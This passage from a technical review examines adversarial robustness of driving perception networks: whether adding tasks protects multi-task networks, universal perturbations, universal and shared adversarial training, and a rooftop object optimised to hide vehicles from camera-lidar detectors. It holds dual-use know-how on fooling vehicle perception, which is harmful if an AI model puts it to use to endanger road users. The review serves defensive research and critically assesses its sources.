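vulnerability ∝ √( [ 1 + (2/M) · Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ᵢ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ) ] / M ),

where Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the covariance between the gradients of tasks i and j. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the right-hand side simplifies to √([1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M). The table gives its value for different numbers of tasks, with a single task as 1.

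| Correlation between gradients | 2 tasks | 4 tasks | 16 tasks | Limit for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation limits the benefit of adding tasks. At ρ = 0.25, more tasks can at most halve the effect, and the first four provide most of that reduction.

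The theorem concerns the average loss, and much of the reduction comes from dividing by M. With four uncorrelated gradients, the best joint attack raises each task's loss by εg/2, half the increase a single-task attack causes on its target. The four increases add up to 2εg, twice the total from a single-task attack. If vulnerability were defined as the change in the summed loss, it would grow with √M instead of shrinking.

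The same problem appears in the extreme case where a designer adds a head that always outputs the same number. The head's gradient is zero, so the average gradient of the two tasks is half as long as before, even though an attack on the original task works exactly as well. This head violates the theorem's assumption that gradients are identically distributed, but it shows that a lower average gradient doesn't necessarily make a task harder to attack.

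### Experiments with joint and single-task attacks

Mao and colleagues first treated every pixel of a segmentation output as a separate task. In a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes, they measured the gradient for random subsets of the output pixels. The gradient shrank as they included more pixels, quickly at first and then more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to correlation between neighbouring pixels, as the theorem would predict.

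They then added whole tasks to networks for Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. The joint gradient generally became shorter with each added task, but it grew when they added depth estimation. They suspect this is because depth values have a large range, which leads to large losses and gradients.

Single-task networks were compared on Cityscapes with networks that also learned depth or image reconstruction. When all the tasks of the three-task network were attacked, its segmentation mIoU was 16.36, slightly above the 15.75 of a segmentation-only network under attack. Its depth error was 5.81, about 15% lower than the 6.81 of a depth-only network under attack. On Taskonomy, the largest gains from adding tasks were 7 points for segmentation and 60% for other tasks.

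These comparisons favour the multi-task networks, because an attacker can use the whole perturbation budget on the only output of a single-task network but has to divide it among the outputs of a multi-task one. Attacking segmentation alone is a fairer test of whether the extra tasks protect it. The theorem predicts no benefit here, because there is only one gradient and nothing can cancel it. Any gain has to come from a change in what the encoder learned.

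Mao and colleagues ran this test on Cityscapes with a smaller network and a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. Higher mIoU means better segmentation, and lower error means better depth estimates. MIM adds momentum to an iterative attack, and Houdini targets mIoU directly.

| Attack | Segmentation alone | With reconstruction | Depth alone | With segmentation | With reconstruction | With both |
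|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 49.61 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 26.79 | 3.16 | 3.01 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 11.22 | 10.80 | 9.69 | 9.74 | 10.41 |
| MIM, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.93 | 12.04 | 10.72 | 10.97 | 11.69 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 | – | – | – | – |

Adding a second task improved every result under attack, though the network still lost most of its accuracy. Depth results were worse with three tasks than with two. The auxiliary tasks had a weight of 0.01 in the three-task network and 0.1 in the two-task networks, so the decline may not be due to the third task alone. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that robustness simply grows with the number of tasks.

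In the largest experiment, Mao and colleagues paired each of 11 Taskonomy tasks with each of the others and attacked only the main task. They report that adding the second task improved robustness in 90 of 110 pairs, though their table shows worse results in 22, which would leave 88. The average improvement over all pairs was 10.2%, but the effect varied widely. Adding segmentation reduced the depth error under attack by 59%, while adding reshading, the task of predicting how a scene looks under new lighting, increased the error of a different depth task by 17%.

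The count of 90 is partly due to selection. For each pair, Mao and colleagues trained networks with two different auxiliary weights and kept the one with the higher accuracy under attack. If the second task had no effect and results differed only by chance, the better of the two networks would still beat the single-task one in two cases out of three, or about 73 of 110. The excess over 73 suggests a real effect, but a smaller one than the count of 90 implies.

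The same paper's results allow a rough comparison between extra tasks and adversarial training. Under the Houdini attack, adversarial training raised the segmentation score from 5.04 to 17.05, about ten times the gain from adding reconstruction. Combining adversarial training with depth as a second task raised it to 19.45. Part of that last gain may come from the training images, because the multi-task network trained on joint attacks as well as attacks on segmentation. Adversarial training also lowered the score on clean images from 48.58 to 41.95.

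### Which assumptions fail

Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the study on Taskonomy with 935 networks and concluded that the theorem's assumptions are too restrictive to hold in practice. They object mainly to the assumption that all task gradients are alike. They argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number or correlation, so adding a fragile task can make the whole network more vulnerable. For instance, adding an uncorrelated task with a gradient of length 10 to a task with a gradient of length 1 raises the length of the average gradient from 1 to about 5.

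They support this with their own theorem. With equal weights, adding a task can raise vulnerability by at most ε times the sum of the new task's gradient length and that of the most vulnerable existing task. This upper limit is always positive, so it allows for an increase but does not prove that one occurs, and it does not contradict the theorem of Mao and colleagues.

The benefit of extra tasks also depends on the type of budget. Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed it for attacks with a Euclidean budget, but found no reliable benefit with a maximum-norm budget, the kind that most researchers use. A two-pixel example suggests why. If two tasks have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (½, ½). Its Euclidean length is 0.71, compared with 1 for either task alone, so averaging helps under a Euclidean budget. Under a maximum-norm budget, the first-order effect is ε times the sum of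 the gradient's absolute values. That sum is still 1 after averaging, so averaging does not help, and the attacker can change one pixel by the full ε against each task.

If the gradients are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are also perpendicular, but their second components cancel when averaged, which halves the sum of absolute values from 2 to 1. Under a maximum-norm budget, uncorrelated gradients therefore do not guarantee that adding tasks makes a network harder to attack. The effect also depends on whether the tasks rely on the same pixels.

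This cannot be the whole explanation for the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues' theorem assumes a Euclidean budget but their experiments used a maximum-norm one. The size of the budget may explain more. Ghamizi and colleagues found that extra tasks gave no reliable protection above 4/255, and Mao and colleagues ran their single-task attacks at that level. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 encoders, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to single-task attacks than their single-task counterparts.

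The two papers also measure damage differently. Mao and colleagues compare errors under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues use the relative increase over the error on clean images. Suppose an attack raises a network's error from 1 to 6, an increase of 5 times the clean error. If an extra task lowers the clean error to 0.8 but leaves the error under attack at 6, the increase becomes 6.5 times the clean error, and the improved network looks more vulnerable by the relative measure.

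### Task weights and a stronger attack

The two studies also weighted tasks differently in training. Mao and colleagues gave auxiliary tasks low weights in the single-task attack tests, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues first used equal weights and then tried weights that earlier research on Taskonomy had chosen for accuracy on clean images. The Taskonomy weights reduced vulnerability to ordinary PGD, with 25 steps and a budget of 8/255, for every pair of tasks they tested.

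Much of this protection disappeared under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and momentum during the search. The table gives the relative increase in error for four main tasks. Surface normals are the directions surfaces face, and occlusion edges are the outlines where one object hides another.

| Main task and auxiliary | PGD: alone | PGD: equal weights | PGD: tuned weights | Auto-PGD: alone | Auto-PGD: equal weights | Auto-PGD: tuned weights |
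|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, with depth | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Depth, with segmentation | 5.61 | 5.74 | 1.25 | 23.9 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Surface normals, with segmentation | 10.8 | 7.43 | 6.61 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Occlusion edges, with segmentation | 22.6 | 12.9 | 6.44 | 81.8 | 135 | 126 |

For depth, the tuned weights appeared to cut vulnerability by more than three-quarters, but under Auto-PGD they did slightly worse than equal weights. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are unhelpful to an attack but the network is no harder to fool. They found a similar result with their own attack, which uses the loss ratios from GradNorm to reweight the tasks during the search, as UniAda later did.

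However, their figures show that extra tasks can make a network less vulnerable. With equal weights, 11 of the 20 pairs were less vulnerable to ordinary PGD than the main task alone, and nine were less vulnerable to Auto-PGD. Surface normals benefited from every auxiliary task under both attacks. These results contradict the paper's statement that single-task networks were never more vulnerable than their multi-task counterparts. The paper also states that every task had at least one helpful auxiliary task under the stronger attacks, but occlusion edges had none under Auto-PGD with equal weights.

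Small differences in these results may be noise. A single-task network has no task weights to change, so its vulnerability should be the same in both halves of the table. For occlusion edges under Auto-PGD, however, the paper reports 81.8 in one half and 68.1 in the other. Differences of that size are weak evidence about the effect of the partner task.

### Choosing auxiliary tasks

Ghamizi and colleagues recommend adding auxiliary tasks that are themselves hard to attack, and not relying on weights for protection. This advice is difficult to apply, as segmentation shows. When they added the losses of a five-task network to the attack one by one, the joint loss became more vulnerable mainly when they added segmentation. But the table above suggests that segmentation had the smallest relative increase in error of the five tasks.

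The two measures give conflicting results partly because their scales differ. Segmentation's cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, while its error (1 − IoU) cannot exceed 1. As an auxiliary task, segmentation improved robustness for all ten partner tasks in Mao and colleagues' experiments, by an average of 20%, and for three of four under Auto-PGD in Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments. A designer who looked only at its effect on the joint loss would have rejected one of the most helpful auxiliary tasks.

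Training and attacking a network for every combination of tasks takes a lot of computation, so Ghamizi and colleagues looked for indicators that require less. Vulnerability measured with a small ResNet-18 encoder had a correlation of 0.94 with vulnerability measured with ResNet-50. Performance on clean images had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness. Vulnerability after a third of the training was a weaker indicator, with a correlation of only 0.55 with the final value.

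The two high correlations are less useful than they look. The published significance levels fit a sample of 25 combinations, which suggests that the calculation pooled five main tasks that differ greatly in vulnerability. An indicator could then correlate strongly with vulnerability just because it differs between occlusion edges, which are fragile, and segmentation, which is not. The pooled correlation doesn't tell a designer which partner is best for a given main task. The correlation with clean performance may also be partly a product of the vulnerability measure, which divides by the clean error.

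The question is still open in recent work. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes how to choose the least vulnerable combination as an unsolved problem. *RobuMTL* (2026), which deals with bad weather instead of attacks, calls the robustness of multi-task networks underexplored and warns that conflicts between tasks grow when a disturbance affects shared features unevenly.

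Other recent experiments outside driving suggest that the training method affects robustness even when the tasks stay the same. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) attacked networks that read two or three handwritten digits in one image, using FGSM on the summed task gradients. Networks trained with its distributionally robust method, which is designed to handle unfavourable shifts in the data, kept more accuracy than those trained with existing methods for balancing tasks. *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that its training objective improved scores under adversarial noise by an average of 27.8% over equal task weights. A robustness figure for "a five-task network" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained.

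Auxiliary tasks can also supplement adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) combines the two and reports that the area under the curve for attacked medical images rose from 50%, the score for random guessing, to 83%. None of these results shows which tasks a driving network should add.

### Evidence from road scenes

Ghamizi and colleagues did not test their objections on driving data. They explain in the preprint that they left out Cityscapes because segmentation-focused datasets vary less and networks trained on them are weak even against single-task attacks. This is reasonable for comparing many tasks, but it leaves open whether their conclusions hold for road scenes.

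Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020), in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, used only road scenes. They trained a segmentation network on 2,975 labelled Cityscapes images and gave it a second head for depth. The depth head learned without depth labels from about 29,000 video frames in KITTI, another driving dataset, by predicting how one frame would look from the camera position of the next. After training, they discarded the depth head and attacked the segmentation output.

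The table gives the share of clean-image mIoU that each network kept under FGSM, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Budget | Segmentation only | Trained with depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.9% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 52.2% |
| 8 | 9.6% | 31.9% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 14.5% |

The network trained with depth also did better on clean images, with an mIoU of 67.4 compared with 63.5. Under attack at a budget of 4, the mIoU works out to about 35 compared with 19. Klingner and colleagues found an advantage under PGD as well.

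Gradient cancellation cannot explain this gain, because the tested network had only one output and the attack used only one loss. The extra data may matter more than the extra task. In one version, Klingner and colleagues kept the depth gradients out of the encoder, so the depth task could not train it directly. The network still did better on clean images than the segmentation-only one. They explain that the KITTI images still affected the encoder's normalisation statistics, and conclude that at least part of the benefit comes from more varied data.

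They do not report the robustness of that version. They found that the gain in robustness on Cityscapes hardly changed with the weight they gave depth, which would fit the data being the cause. Passing the same KITTI frames through the encoder without a depth task, then attacking the resulting network, would separate the two explanations. They attacked only segmentation, so the experiment does not show whether depth became more robust.

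Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz (2021) used attacks to study how tasks relate to one another in *UniNet*, a network that detects objects, segments the scene by class and by individual object, and estimates depth for the scene and for each object. Targeted and untargeted attacks on Cityscapes images showed strong interactions among the semantic tasks and among the geometric tasks. This fits results from the OmniDet-derived network, in which an attack on segmentation did most of its cross-task damage to detection.

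If strong interactions between tasks reflect correlated gradients, adding a second semantic task would produce less gradient cancellation than adding a geometric one. But choosing the least related tasks risks negative transfer.

More recent results on driving images suggest that similar encoders make tasks fail together. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* tested six object detectors and five instance segmentation networks, all separate, on images from the driving dataset BDD100K. A PGD attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 encoder cut its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The same attacked images cut the mAP of a segmentation network with the same type of encoder from 19.8 to 1.5, but a segmentation network with a Transformer encoder fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

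The paper therefore suggests that using a separate type of encoder for each task may be more secure than sharing one, although this would lose the main advantage of multi-task networks, which is that they save computation. A new task can be added as another head on the same encoder or as an independent network. Both give the vehicle another output, but the independent network also adds features that the attacker has to disturb separately.

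### A lower average loss and a safer vehicle

Mao and colleagues argue that if an attack fools either object classification or depth, a vehicle can still rely on the other to prevent an accident. This works only if the other output stays correct and the vehicle can identify which one is correct. They also acknowledge that a single-task attack is more effective against its target, and that misclassifying a traffic light's colour may be enough to cause an accident.

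Suppose again that four tasks have uncorrelated gradients of equal length, under a Euclidean budget. A single-task attack raises its target's loss by 1 unit and leaves the other losses unchanged, while a joint attack raises each of the four losses by 0.5. If a task fails when its loss rises by 0.4, the joint attack makes all four fail, even though averaging halves its effect on each task. If the threshold is 0.6, the joint attack makes no task fail, but a single-task attack still disables whichever task the attacker chooses.

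Cancellation can therefore protect a vehicle that needs any one of its four outputs, but only if the perturbation budget is too small to make all four fail together. It does not protect a vehicle that depends on a particular output, such as the steering angle.

A joint attack may also be weak because the search for a perturbation was flawed, as it was when Liu and colleagues weighted detection and depth equally. Researchers should rule out a poorly balanced attack before crediting gradient cancellation with protecting a network.

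### The case of a universal perturbation

Mao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image, so extending it to universal perturbations is an inference. The theorem also assumes that gradients have mean zero, which makes this extension difficult. To first order, a fixed pattern δ changes a task's average loss by δ · r̄, where r̄ is the task's gradient averaged over all images. If r̄ were zero, no universal perturbation would have a first-order effect on that loss. Since universal perturbations do work, either real gradients do not average out to zero or the attacks depend on effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

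Without the zero-mean assumption, the same averaging argument applies to the mean gradients r̄, whose correlation can differ from that of the gradients on individual images. For example, two tasks might have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) on one image, and (1, −1) and (1, 1) on another. The gradients are perpendicular on each image, so an image-specific joint attack with a Euclidean budget raises the average loss 29% less than an attack on one task raises that task's loss. But both tasks have the mean gradient (1, 0), so the same universal perturbation is best for both, and a universal joint attack is as effective as a universal attack on one task. Other gradients could produce the opposite result, so measurements on individual images cannot show whether extra tasks protect a network from a universal perturbation.

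*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) directly tested a universal joint attack by comparing universal perturbations optimised against depth alone with others optimised equally against depth and segmentation. In white-box tests, adding segmentation significantly strengthened both FGSM and a version of it with momentum. The paper suggests that segmentation adds high-level information to the search. Like UniAda's steering-only search, the depth-only search probably missed stronger patterns that the joint search found.

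## Training against a perturbation reused across road scenes

Adding tasks affects a network's robustness to universal perturbations only indirectly, through the features the encoder learns. A more direct defence is to compute such a perturbation during training and train the network to resist it. This is worth the extra computation only if one pattern can damage perception in many road scenes. UniAda does not show whether one can, because Zhang and colleagues scored each steering-and-speed pattern on the clip for which they had computed it.

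### One pattern on many road images

Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for segmentation in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*. They attacked ICNet, a network that can process about 20 large camera images per second and had an mIoU of 67.26% on the clean Cityscapes validation images. Their perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255.

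They used an existing method, Fast Feature Fool, which needs access to the network but no images. It feeds the pattern itself into the network, as if it were a photograph, and minimises

J(δ) = −log ∏ₗ ‖fₗ(δ)‖₂,

where fₗ(δ) is the response of layer l. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling the response of any layer lowers J by the same amount, however large that layer's values normally are. The resulting pattern triggers strong responses throughout the network, which can swamp its response to the scene.

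The search uses no photographs, so the pattern isn't fitted to any Cityscapes image. In all four examples that Bär and colleagues show, cars or pedestrians disappear from ICNet's output. The rest of the segmentation also looks unrealistic. Their image-specific attack was subtler, since it deleted only the cars or the pedestrians and filled the gap with the nearest class. A plausibility check would therefore be more likely to catch the universal attack.

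Bär and colleagues also tried cleaning the image before segmentation. Image quilting replaces each small patch with the most similar one from a library of a million clean patches. The non-local means filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels whose surroundings look similar. On average over the validation set, non-local means worked better against the universal pattern and quilting worked better against the image-specific attack. Using both together worked best against each attack. A defence's results on image-specific perturbations may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles universal ones. Neither attack accounted for the cleaning, and they acknowledge that other researchers have broken similar defences by approximating gradients through them.

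### A "cross-task" pattern for object detectors

In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker can compute a universal pattern without access to the target detector. They trained generator networks to produce patterns that fool image classifiers on ImageNet photographs, then added those patterns to the input of two object detectors.

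"Cross-task" here means transfer from a classifier to a detector. The two were separate networks, so the term does not refer to effects between tasks inside one multi-task network. This is also not a joint attack, because the generators targeted only classification. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024) classifies attacks independently by whether they work on one image or several, one model or several, and one task or several. The patterns from 2020 work across several images, models and tasks.

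The perturbation budget was 20, twice that of Bär and colleagues. The table gives the strongest result for each detector.

| Detector | Test images | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 40,504 from COCO | 40.9% | 10.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,952 from PASCAL VOC | 69.5% | 24.1% |

These images come from datasets not used to train the generators, but each result is the best of many variants scored on the same images. With the more successful of the two generator designs, the loss for YOLOv3 ranged from 12.1 to 30.9 percentage points, depending on the classifier, the number of training classes and how the pattern was fitted to the image.

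With the other generator design, a recursive U-Net, YOLOv3 lost 19.3 points when the pattern was stretched to the size of the image, whether the generator had trained on 10 ImageNet classes or 1,000. The loss also hardly changed with the classifier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generator's recursive design is the reason. The pattern may just be a strong texture that makes objects harder to detect, rather than one that exploits features classifiers and detectors share. A random pattern with the same perturbation budget would have been a useful control.

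Despite the paper's title, its two test sets, COCO and PASCAL VOC, consist of everyday photographs rather than road scenes. The published examples include a teddy bear, a bed and a boat.

### Separate worst cases and one shared worst case

Image-specific adversarial training finds the worst perturbation for each image and then averages the losses. Universal adversarial training reverses the order. For N training images, it averages over the images and then finds the maximum:

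minimise over θ: max over δ of [ (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ].

As noted earlier, an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also use the same one every time. At the same budget, the worst shared perturbation therefore cannot cause a higher mean loss than the separate worst cases:

max over δ of [ (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ] ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

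Suppose there are two images and the budget allows only two patterns, A and B.

| Perturbation | Loss on image 1 | Loss on image 2 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A on both | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Pattern B on both | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Worst pattern for each image | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

An attacker who must use one pattern for both images would choose A, with a mean loss of 3.5. An attacker who can choose a pattern for each image would use A on the first and B on the second, with a mean loss of 4.5. The two means are equal only if the same pattern causes the highest loss on every image, as it does for the steering output of a linear network.

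Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, also prove that a universal perturbation cannot cause a higher mean loss than image-specific perturbations can, and that perturbations shared within groups of images fall between the two. Merging two groups forces the attacker to use one perturbation where it could have used two, so the highest mean loss it can cause falls or stays the same. Mummadi et al. train against these shared perturbations. A perturbation for a small group takes much less computation than a universal one, and the loss it causes is a closer upper limit on the universal loss than the image-specific loss is.

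### Keeping one perturbation throughout training

The network changes after every batch, and computing a universal pattern from scratch each time would be far too slow because it usually takes many passes over the images. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) avoid this by keeping a single pattern throughout training and refining it as the network changes.

For each batch, they first update the network's parameters to reduce its loss on images with the current pattern added. They then compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, move each of its pixel values by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the results to the budget of −ε to +ε. A value at +ε drops to 0 if its gradient turns negative, then to −ε if the next gradient is also negative. The pattern can therefore change completely within two batches, but it keeps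 any part that still raises the loss.

This continual updating is the main improvement over the earlier defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who fine-tuned a classifier on a fixed pool of patterns and found that new patterns still fooled it. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that such a network overfits to the pool. They also doubt that a pattern updated only once per batch can always keep up with changes in the network.

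Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8. They computed a new universal perturbation against each trained network. The table gives the accuracy on validation images.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Image-specific, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Image-specific, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
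| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Universal training gave the highest accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.7 points. After image-specific training with PGD, the universal attack reduced accuracy by only about one point, but the training had already lowered clean accuracy by eight points and took about four times as much computation as universal training. Universal training normally doubles training time, but a faster version avoids this by updating the perturbation and the network in the same step.

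On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that uses less computation did worse here, with 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images. All of these results are for image classifiers from well before 2025.

Both teams also had to stop a few images from dominating the search for a pattern. A classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a pattern can reach a high average by making the network extremely wrong about one image. Suppose one pattern gives three images losses of 12, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives each a loss of 2. The first has the higher mean, at about 4.1, but causes a serious error on only one image. If losses above 1.6 count as 1.6, the means become 0.6 and 1.6, so the search picks the second pattern, which affects all three images.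 Mummadi and colleagues capped the loss at about this level. UniAda's exponential loss also changes little when a pattern increases the error on an already misled frame.

### Where the guarantee stops

The inequality compares true worst cases, but a developer only knows the perturbations that a search has found. In the two-image example, a poor image-specific search might find pattern B for the first image and pattern A for the second, giving losses of 1 and 2 and a mean of 1.5. The developer might then conclude that no universal perturbation can raise the mean loss above 1.5, although applying pattern A to both images raises it to 3.5.

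Similarly, a universal pattern cut accuracy to 51.0% on the CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, a one-step search. Image-specific training had allowed the same pattern on every image, so the network's accuracy under the worst image-specific attack cannot be higher than 51.0%. The one-step search had left the network vulnerable to a single fixed pattern.

The inequality does not guarantee that a network robust to universal perturbations will also be robust to image-specific ones. The universally trained network with 91.8% accuracy under the universal attack had only 17.2% accuracy under an image-specific PGD attack. A second version, trained with a different rule for updating the pattern, had 91.6% accuracy under the universal attack but just 2.6% under PGD. A developer who tested only universal patterns would have considered the two networks equally robust.

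The guarantee also applies only if the budget is the same in training and testing. Shafahi and colleagues note that image-specific changes of 2 per pixel value are often enough to degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier considerably, while universal attacks typically use 10. They knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand image-specific attacks at a budget of 10. The inequality does not guarantee that a network trained at a budget of 2 will resist a universal pattern at 10, though it may.

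A defence called randomised smoothing avoids the problem of weak searches because it does not search for attacks at all. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. Yan and Yin give the distance within which no perturbation can change that label:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent label, p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than R, including universal ones.

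However, R is a Euclidean length. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. A pattern that changes every value by 10/255 in an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has a length of about 98, roughly 300 times R. The guarantee in this example is therefore far too weak to cover the kind of pattern that Bär and colleagues used.

### Shared training for road segmentation

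Mummadi and colleagues tested shared training on road scenes using FCN-8, an early segmentation network, and the 2,975 Cityscapes training images at half their original resolution. The targeted attacks were designed to make the network output the same false street scene for every image. An attack succeeded if 95% of the pixels matched that scene. The untargeted attacks used the same 95% threshold but had no particular wrong output as a target.

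The table gives the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded, so higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Training | Clean IoU | Image-specific, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Image-specific | about 45% | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared by groups of five | about 45% | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Compared with image-specific training, shared training nearly doubled robustness to universal perturbations but roughly halved robustness to image-specific ones. Both reduced performance on clean images by a similar amount. Mummadi and colleagues explain that an image-specific perturbation can erase an edge because the attacker knows where the edge is, while a universal one has to work on unknown images and so can only add structure, such as the outlines of the false scene. Shared training therefore mainly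 teaches the network to ignore added structure.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing perturbations across images. Mummadi and colleagues trained the shared version with a budget of 30 and the image-specific version with a budget of 8, because they chose settings that gave similar performance on clean images. The budgets in the table are also upper limits on robustness, since a better search might succeed with a smaller change. They computed the universal patterns on validation images and tested them on only 16 others.

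For driving, the 95% threshold is a bigger problem. A pedestrian covers a tiny part of the image, so a pattern can hide every pedestrian while causing far fewer than 95% of pixels to be misclassified. Mummadi and colleagues mention earlier work in which universal perturbations hid nearby pedestrians from a segmentation network. The untargeted figure of 47.8 shows that a clearly visible pattern is needed to ruin the whole output, but a much weaker one might still cause a collision.

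### One object that hides many vehicles

The attacks described so far alter the pixels of a camera image. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, studied a simulated object on the roof of another vehicle, where a self-driving car's camera and lidar both detect it. They optimised the object's shape and colours to work on any vehicle in any scene. The attack is universal because the same object is reused, although the pixels it changes differ from image to image. A limit of a few units of change per pixel value does not describe such an object, because it completely replaces part of the image.

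The target was MMF, a detector that projects camera features into three-dimensional space and combines them with lidar features. The object had to cause two kinds of error, so its objective was

minimise, on average over the dataset: L_miss + λ₁ · L_false + λ₂ · L_smooth.

L_miss falls as the detector loses confidence in boxes around the vehicle that carries the object, and L_false falls as it gains confidence in boxes where nothing exists. L_smooth keeps the object's surface smooth. The joint objective covers two kinds of mistake within one task.

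Tu and colleagues used 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a larger dataset recorded in North American cities. A vehicle counts as missed if the detector found it before the object appeared but not afterwards. A false detection is a new box that hardly overlaps any real object. Both sensors always registered the object, but in some tests the optimisation used the gradients of only one.

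| Object optimised against | KITTI: missed | KITTI: false | KITTI: either | XENITH: missed | XENITH: false | XENITH: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 2.0% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Lidar | 8.0% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Camera | 26.1% | 3.4% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% | 49.6% |
| Both | 32.8% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |

Adding a camera made the detector more robust to lidar attacks, which succeeded 32.6% of the time on a lidar-only detector and 15.3% on MMF. But the camera could also be attacked, and it was an easier target than the lidar. On XENITH, an object optimised against the camera alone succeeded almost as often as one optimised against both sensors.

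Tu and colleagues describe optimising the object over the entire dataset, so the success rates within each dataset are weak evidence about unseen vehicles. When they transferred the objects between datasets, the KITTI object succeeded on 16.9% of XENITH vehicles, and the XENITH object on 18.2% of KITTI vehicles. These rates are around twice those of a random object, but much lower than on the original data. The scenes, sensors and trained detector all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the decline.

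### Adversarial training with feature denoising

Tu and colleagues then trained the detector to resist the object. Simulating an object in both sensors is slow, so they kept one object throughout training and updated it five times for each detector update. This is a version of "free" adversarial training, which is based on work by Shafahi and colleagues.

Tu and colleagues also added denoising blocks to the camera branch. These blocks apply non-local means to the network's features, so each feature becomes partly an average of similar features elsewhere in the image. Adversarial perturbations tend to create noise-like responses in the features, and averaging weakens those responses. Tu and colleagues trained the blocks together with the rest of the network, whereas Bär and colleagues filtered pixels before passing them to an already trained network.

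The table gives the results on XENITH. Clean AP measures detection performance without an attack.

| Defence | Missed | False | Either | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 9.5% | 49.6% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial training | 7.8% | at least 7.1% | 15.0% | about 84% |
| Adversarial training with denoising | 3.6% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 84.0% |

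(The false-detection rate for adversarial training alone is a lower limit, worked out by subtracting the missed rate from the combined rate. It assumes that all three rates refer to the same vehicles.)

JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image, had almost no effect. Tu and colleagues suggest that an object that has to work at many angles and distances cannot depend on fine detail. Liu and colleagues' smooth car texture is consistent with this. The filters that helped ICNet were tested against a fixed pattern of pixels, so they may not help against physical objects.

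Adversarial training with denoising cut the rate of missed vehicles by more than nine-tenths, to 3.6%, and lowered clean AP by only 0.7 points. The 3.6% rate is below the 5.1% that a random object caused in the undefended detector, so on this measure the defence removed nearly all of the attacker's gain from optimising the object.

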